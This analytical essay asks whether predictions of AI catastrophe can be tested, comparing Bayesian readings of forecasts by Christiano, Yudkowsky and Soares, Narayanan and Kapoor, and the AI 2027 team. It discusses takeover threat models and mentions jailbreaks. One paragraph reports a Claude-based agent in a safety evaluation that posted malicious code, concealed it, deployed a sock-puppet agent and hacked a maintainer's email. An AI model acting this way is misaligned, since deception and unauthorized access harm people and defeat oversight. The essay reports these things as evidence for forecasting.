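The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out something people could observe. Einstein's theory of gravity predicted that starlight would bend by a particular amount near the Sun, and astronomers could have refuted it by measuring a different amount during the 1919 eclipse. Popper contrasted this with Alfred Adler's psychology, in which feelings of inferiority could explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies saving one. The theory that AIs have alien drives has the same flaw if its supporters treat both an AI's blackmail and its kindness as signs of those drives.

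Scientists seldom give up a theory after one failed prediction, and often they are right not to. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where it should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that spot. When Mercury also strayed, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory eventually explained Mercury's orbit.

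Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who built on Popper's work, distinguished good revisions of a theory from evasions. He called a revision progressive if it predicts something new and the prediction turns out to be right. A theory is degenerating if people keep revising it only to absorb facts they already know.

By this standard, MIRI's change of view is a mixed case. Yudkowsky once expected a small group with a clever algorithm to build powerful AI, and played down the role of computing power. He did not foresee that large networks trained on human writing would become capable and mostly polite. Someone who replies only that the politeness is superficial protects the theory without making it more testable.

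But Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that unusual conditions will expose the strangeness underneath, which can be tested. They note that expert attackers can often "jailbreak" a new model (make it ignore its rules) within hours of its release, and that no company has managed to prevent this. If skilled attackers failed to break a released model for a year, that would count against their claim. The test is modest, because many optimists also expect jailbreaks to continue.

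The theory of human drives should be judged the same way. If it only means that people can find a human parallel for any misbehaviour after the event, it too explains everything. The theory would be more useful if Barnett and colleagues named some kinds of misbehaviour that they don't expect to see. S.K.'s spirals might then count as evidence against it.

### Alleged false alarms

Some critics say that doom predictions can be tested and have already failed, often claiming that people thought every new technology, from trains to electricity, would end the world. A supporter of AI safety looked into this around the beginning of 2025 and found much smaller fears. Victorian doctors worried that the shaking and speed of trains might drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared electric wires after several people had died. Some people did fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator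 near Geneva, would create a black hole and swallow the Earth, but physicists strongly disagreed. With AI, many leading researchers share the fear. This makes the earlier scares a poor guide, though it doesn't show that the researchers are right.

The same writer asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed, but received none that met this standard. One reply mentioned a nonprofit that had proposed strict rules for models trained with as few as 10²³ operations, although Meta had probably already released a model trained with more. Another said an activist group had once claimed that every model above that size risked causing extinction. The writer couldn't verify this, but thought it would be the clearest case of crying wolf if true. Other critics brought up GPT-2, which OpenAI initially withheld in 2019, but the company was worried about misinformation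 and similar misuse, not extinction.

This was not a severe test either, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and the writer's followers mostly shared the writer's views. The result does support distinguishing between asking for a rule and predicting a disaster. Someone may want to regulate a model that has only a 1 percent chance of causing great harm, just as the doctor warned against each larger dose of an experimental drug.

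Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* compares Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who predicted in 1968 that overpopulation would soon cause enormous famines. When they didn't come, Ehrlich maintained that he had only got the dates wrong. The article asks for the latest date by which Yudkowsky would admit to a similar mistake, and predicts that he never will.

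Yudkowsky has mostly avoided giving dates. Randall, a participant in these debates, quotes him as calling the naming of particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity." This protects him from missing a predicted date, as Ehrlich did, but it also means he can't claim much credit if powerful AI arrives soon.

Yudkowsky once came close to making a dated forecast. According to Big Think's *Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come*, he said that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of "living to see kindergarten". Those children will reach kindergarten in 2027 or 2028, so the forecast has not failed yet. If "a fair chance" meant 50 percent and they all live to that age, someone who had thought this forecast and a no-risk view equally likely should lower their belief in the forecast from 50 to 33 percent. If it meant 80 percent, they should lower it only to 44 percent.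 Because the wording is vague, Yudkowsky could choose the reading that counts less against his forecast.

In *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, Internet of Bugs accuses the team behind AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, of moving its dates back whenever it turns out to be wrong. The team had said that it already expected dates later than 2027 when it published the scenario, and that it had since moved them later still.

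A forecaster can have a legitimate reason to move a predicted date back. If someone thinks an event has a constant 16 percent chance of happening each year, their median date is always about four years away, so each year without the event moves it back by a year. They would be at fault if they did this without becoming less confident in the 16 percent, or if news could only ever move the date in one direction. The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, reported in 2026 that AI had recently improved at programming faster than its forecasters had expected, which makes it harder to argue that the group only finds reasons for delay.

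*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* argues that failed predictions of the end of the world should not reassure anyone, because no one would have survived to see one come true (the "anthropic shadow"). This argument can't excuse Paul Ehrlich's failed prediction of mass famine, because a famine that killed hundreds of millions would have left billions of people to confirm that he was right.

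The writer who collected the alleged false alarms thinks it will be fair to say that the AI safety movement cried wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity has appeared within ten years. Like most of the tournament's questions about AI, this deadline mainly tests how fast AI improves, not whether it is dangerous.

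## Three claims put through the same checks

A deadline is useful only if people know what is supposed to happen by then. Six questions show what a claim about AI catastrophe commits its holder to, whether the claim is alarming or reassuring:

1. What event would settle it?
2. By when?
3. Under what condition?
4. How does the hazard rate change over time?
5. What does the claim predict before the decisive event that its rivals don't?
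6. What would make its holder give it up?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several things people may mean by AI "timelines", including the arrival of a very capable system, the point of no return after which human decisions no longer matter, a visible takeover, and everyone's death. The point of no return is a poor choice of event for a test because it could pass unnoticed. Someone could then say that a quiet year came after the disaster instead of before it.

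Three well-known claims differ widely on the six questions. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human ratings, sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is a "normal technology", like electricity. The table compares each claim with the view that there is no risk, starting from even odds and supposing that three years pass without a catastrophe.

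| Claim | Likelihood ratio | Belief after three quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover within three years, if "high risk" means 10% | 0.9 | 47% |
| The same, if it means 30% | 0.7 | 41% |
| The same, if it means 50% | 0.5 | 33% |
| The same, if it means 60% | 0.4 | 29% |
| Superintelligence kills everyone, but nobody has built one | 1 | 50% |
| Superintelligence has a 95% chance of killing everyone within three years, and one has existed throughout | 0.05 | 5% |
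| AI is a normal technology, with a 1% risk of catastrophe in three years | 0.99 | 49.7% |

The 95 and 1 percent are illustrative readings, not figures from the people who make those claims.

### Christiano's three years

Christiano made his claim at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth, and that a person would be as helpless to stop them as to stop the American military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require it. Survivors could therefore confirm that a takeover had happened, so the anthropic shadow can't explain away a period without one.

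Christiano followed the vague phrase "high risk" with a number. He said that if AI development continues as fast as possible, a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". He hopes the risk is lower because governments may slow development, though he thinks it would still be exceptionally high. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published a week later, he described the risk over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and said it would be significantly more than 10% if developers go full speed ahead.

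These figures imply that the risk rises from year to year. If it is 10 percent in the first year and 50 percent over all three, it has to average about 25 percent a year in the other two. A quiet first year would lower belief in the claim only from 50 to 47 percent, and most of the evidence would come later. This calculation is rough because the 10 percent allows for some slowing down and the coin flip doesn't.

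OpenAI and Anthropic have already slowed some of their training, so in late 2029 a defender of the claim could also use the full-speed condition as an excuse and say it was never met. To prevent this, Christiano could state now what would count as a slowdown and how much risk would remain if one happened. If he put the remaining risk at 20 percent, three quiet years would have a likelihood ratio of 0.8 instead of 0.5.

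His estimates have changed mainly in their timing. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, with no deadline, and at about 50 percent without any policy effort to avoid it. He warned that such numbers were very imprecise and that he might say 33 percent one day and 66 percent another. In an earlier interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano*, his timelines were 15 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. He now sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

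Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports two reasons for the change. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and METR had found that AI progress at Anthropic was accelerating. Both are good reasons to expect powerful AI sooner, but neither shows that it would try to take control.

Christiano's evidence about behaviour includes an incident described in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). During a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to support the change, and hacked the maintainer's email. This is a precursor in the sense used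 for nuclear reactors, since an AI would probably need to deceive people and break into their accounts to take over. But the agent was trying to complete its assigned task, and people who think developers can fix these faults would also have expected some such incidents.

The forecast for superintelligence provides an earlier test. Suppose a rival forecaster gives superintelligence only a 2 percent chance of arriving within the year. If it arrives, the odds in Christiano's favour should be multiplied by about 17, and if it doesn't, they should fall by about a third. That would test his view of how fast AI is improving, but not his view of how dangerous it is. If a takeover within the year requires superintelligence, a takeover risk of more than 10 percent and a one in three chance of superintelligence imply a more than 30 percent chance that a superintelligence would take over, which people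 could test only after someone had built one.

Christiano should lower his estimate if the evidence that raised it weakens. If METR's finding turned out to be wrong, or the acceleration stopped, he should move partway back to his older dates. He should also lower his estimate of the danger if researchers showed that training could reliably remove behaviour like the Claude agent's.

### If anyone builds it

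Yudkowsky and Soares predict in their book that humans will go extinct if someone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. They set no deadline. On their view, the hazard from superintelligence is zero until someone builds one and then extremely high, so a year with no catastrophe in which nobody built one has a likelihood ratio of 1. The absence of a catastrophe so far is therefore not evidence for or against their thesis.

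If Christiano's one in three is about right, however, the thesis could face its decisive test within a year or so. If a superintelligence had existed for three years without killing anyone, that would be very strong evidence against the thesis, unless its defenders could explain it away. They could say that the system wasn't really a superintelligence, that its developers had used different methods, or that it was still waiting for its chance. To rule out these replies, they need to define a superintelligence and "methods like today's", and say how long they expect the catastrophe to take, before anyone builds one.

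We can get evidence about the thesis before that test. The thesis would be weaker if models behaved well in experiments that offered them an apparent chance to take control, if predictions based on a model's internal workings proved correct, or if people managed to correct a long run of growing failures. If a safety method worked without changes on several much stronger generations of models, it would also be more plausible that it could work on a superintelligence.

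Suppose a defender of the book gives a safety method a 20 percent chance of working unchanged for three more generations of models, and a critic gives it 60 percent. A reader who began with even odds should give the defender's view a 25 percent chance of being right if the method works that long, and a 67 percent chance if it doesn't.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor first set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI normal doesn't mean it will be unimportant. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. Their thesis combines a description of current AI, a prediction about its future, and advice about how to treat it. Only the description and the prediction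 can turn out to be false.

The thesis centres on a long chain of causes between what AI can do and its effects on society. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which leaves many opportunities to intervene. They call this "a very weak claim" and say many readers find it almost tautological. Such a weak claim is unlikely to be wrong, but it also rules out very little. Their rejection of a "fast takeoff", in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable, is bolder and easier to test.

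They also warned readers not to adopt the thesis because GPT-5 had disappointed them. This is consistent, since the relevant evidence is about effects on society, and a model's strength or weakness neither refutes nor supports the thesis. They point out that Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, made forecasts in 2021 that were remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as he has conceded. That gives some support to the idea that the chain from technology to social effects is long and unpredictable, though it is only one forecaster's record.

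Narayanan has since stated more clearly when the thesis would stop being useful. In September 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began improving itself. In his July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as a possible cause. The two statements are compatible if self-improvement turns out to be gradual. But he concedes more in the later one, which makes the thesis easier to refute.

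He reportedly also said in an interview that he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. A sceptical claim needs a dated condition like this, but people can disagree about what counts as "fairly general-purpose", so they should have agreed on a list of tasks in advance.

"Discontinuity" needs a definition too. Anthropic defines "dramatic acceleration" as AI progress twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's investigation that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Responding to a related Anthropic chart, Narayanan argued that handing tasks to AI is a long way from an intelligence explosion. He says many software companies now have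 AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and deliver new software only moderately faster.

He also predicts no discontinuity even if AI automates every task in most cognitive jobs, because people will still do the work between tasks, which nobody can specify. His main rivals, the AI Futures Project team behind AI 2027, replied to the original essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They expected a loop of self-improvement to begin within 2 to 10 years and make such limits irrelevant. Suppose Narayanan gave a 10 percent chance that AI progress would at least triple in speed once AI could do every specifiable research task, and his rivals gave 70 percent. If progress did speed up that much, the odds favouring his view over theirs would fall by a factor of seven, and if it didn't, they would triple.

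### When a forecaster moves the date

A forecaster who pushes back a predicted date should name the evidence for the change and become less confident in the view that produced the old date.

Suppose someone is 80 percent confident in a theory that implies a 60 percent chance of takeover in any three-year period, and thinks there is no risk if the theory is false. After three years without a takeover, their confidence should fall to 62 percent. If they move the deadline back three years and there is still no takeover, it should fall to 39 percent, and after a third such period to 20 percent. A forecaster who has moved the deadline back three times and is still 80 percent confident has ignored nine years of evidence, unless they can point to other evidence that offsets it.

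The AI Futures Project has published enough of its revisions for outsiders to check them. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65 percent as fast as their scenario predicted. At that pace, the rapid takeoff their scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, more data had raised the figure to about 75 percent. By the same arithmetic, the takeoff would then run from August 2027 to late 2028.

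*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives four reasons for moving Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Three are a new version of METR's measurements, results from new models, and a faster estimated trend. The fourth is that one model impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of what AI would need to complete reliably from three-year tasks to one-year tasks. This change may be reasonable, but outsiders can't check it as they can check a measurement.

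The largest revision came in November. METR had guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 is about 1.7). All of them now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of such an AI arriving before 2029 at 50 percent.

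They also admitted that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up this large by November. The surprise made the forecast more alarming, but it still counts against the model. If a rival model had given the same result a 20 percent chance, the odds should shift towards the rival by a factor of at least five. Lifland and colleagues discuss what may have gone wrong. One of their new forecasts keeps only the runs of the old model that match METR's estimate, so it relies on a model that has just failed a test. They also use simpler extrapolations, which is easier to justify. Most of these point to the second half of 2027 or to 2028.

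However, Naam calculated that, for tasks AI completes 80 percent of the time, the original AI 2027 scenario implied lengths more than 110 times those OpenAI and Google had measured in their own work. The scenario can therefore look five months behind reality on acceleration but far ahead of it on the length of real tasks. Forecasters who choose the measure only afterwards can nearly always find one that supports their view.

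Mowshowitz complains that many of the November revisions came too late, because the laboratories had been reporting fast progress for months. If forecasters could have guessed METR's findings, they should have made most of the change to their forecasts before METR published them.

Sceptics have to revise their views too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months tended to take between six and 18 months. A forecast that is a year too early can still be much more accurate than one that expected the same development in ten years, so the company leaders' errors should be compared with the sceptics'.

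### Believing a claim and acting on it

A precaution can be worthwhile even if the risk is too small to test. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion a year and removes a tenth of the risk of a disaster that would cost $100 trillion. The measure pays for itself if the risk is above 0.1 percent a year. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 years without such a disaster to exclude a risk that high. A government can adopt the measure without believing that a disaster is likely, so the people who proposed it can't cite its adoption as evidence that they were right.

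The case for a more expensive measure depends more on whose risk estimate is right. A pause that cost $1 trillion a year and removed half the risk would be worth its cost only if the yearly risk were above 2 percent. On these numbers, someone who accepts Christiano's 10 percent should support the pause, and someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent should oppose it.

The pause Christiano proposes also rests on a separate argument about theft. He wants laboratories to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from being stolen, which he thinks would take at least several months and possibly a year. Otherwise, he argues, a laboratory that slowed down for safety could lose its methods to a rival that didn't. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely could still accept this argument for national security reasons.

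People with very different forecasts agree about some precautions. Narayanan doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion, yet he considers fully autonomous self-improvement a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power used in training. He and Kapoor also wrote an essay with members of the AI 2027 team, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, 2025). According to an AI-generated abstract of the essay, they want independent audits, more openness from developers, and safeguards against unmonitored self-improvement. The abstract also includes a prediction that readers can check, that AI will keep failing at routine real-world tasks until at least 2029.

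In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo had a similar exchange with Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the essay that called the book's story unfalsifiable. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20 percent, and Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. If none has happened by then, the odds favouring Kokotajlo's view over Erdil's should fall by more than a third. Both agree that even a 20 percent chance justifies a serious plan, so neither thinks it would be wise to wait for that result. Mowshowitz adds that a good plan has to work whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or much later.

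This reasoning can justify almost any precaution if people put no limit on the loss from extinction. In the example of the safety measure, raising the assumed loss from the disaster a thousandfold would lower the break-even risk from 0.1 percent to one in a million. People who reason this way need some reason to think the risk is large enough, beyond the fact that nobody can exclude it. They also have to apply the same standard to the precaution. If a pause had even a small chance of giving the lead to a more reckless developer, they would have to count the same enormous loss against it.
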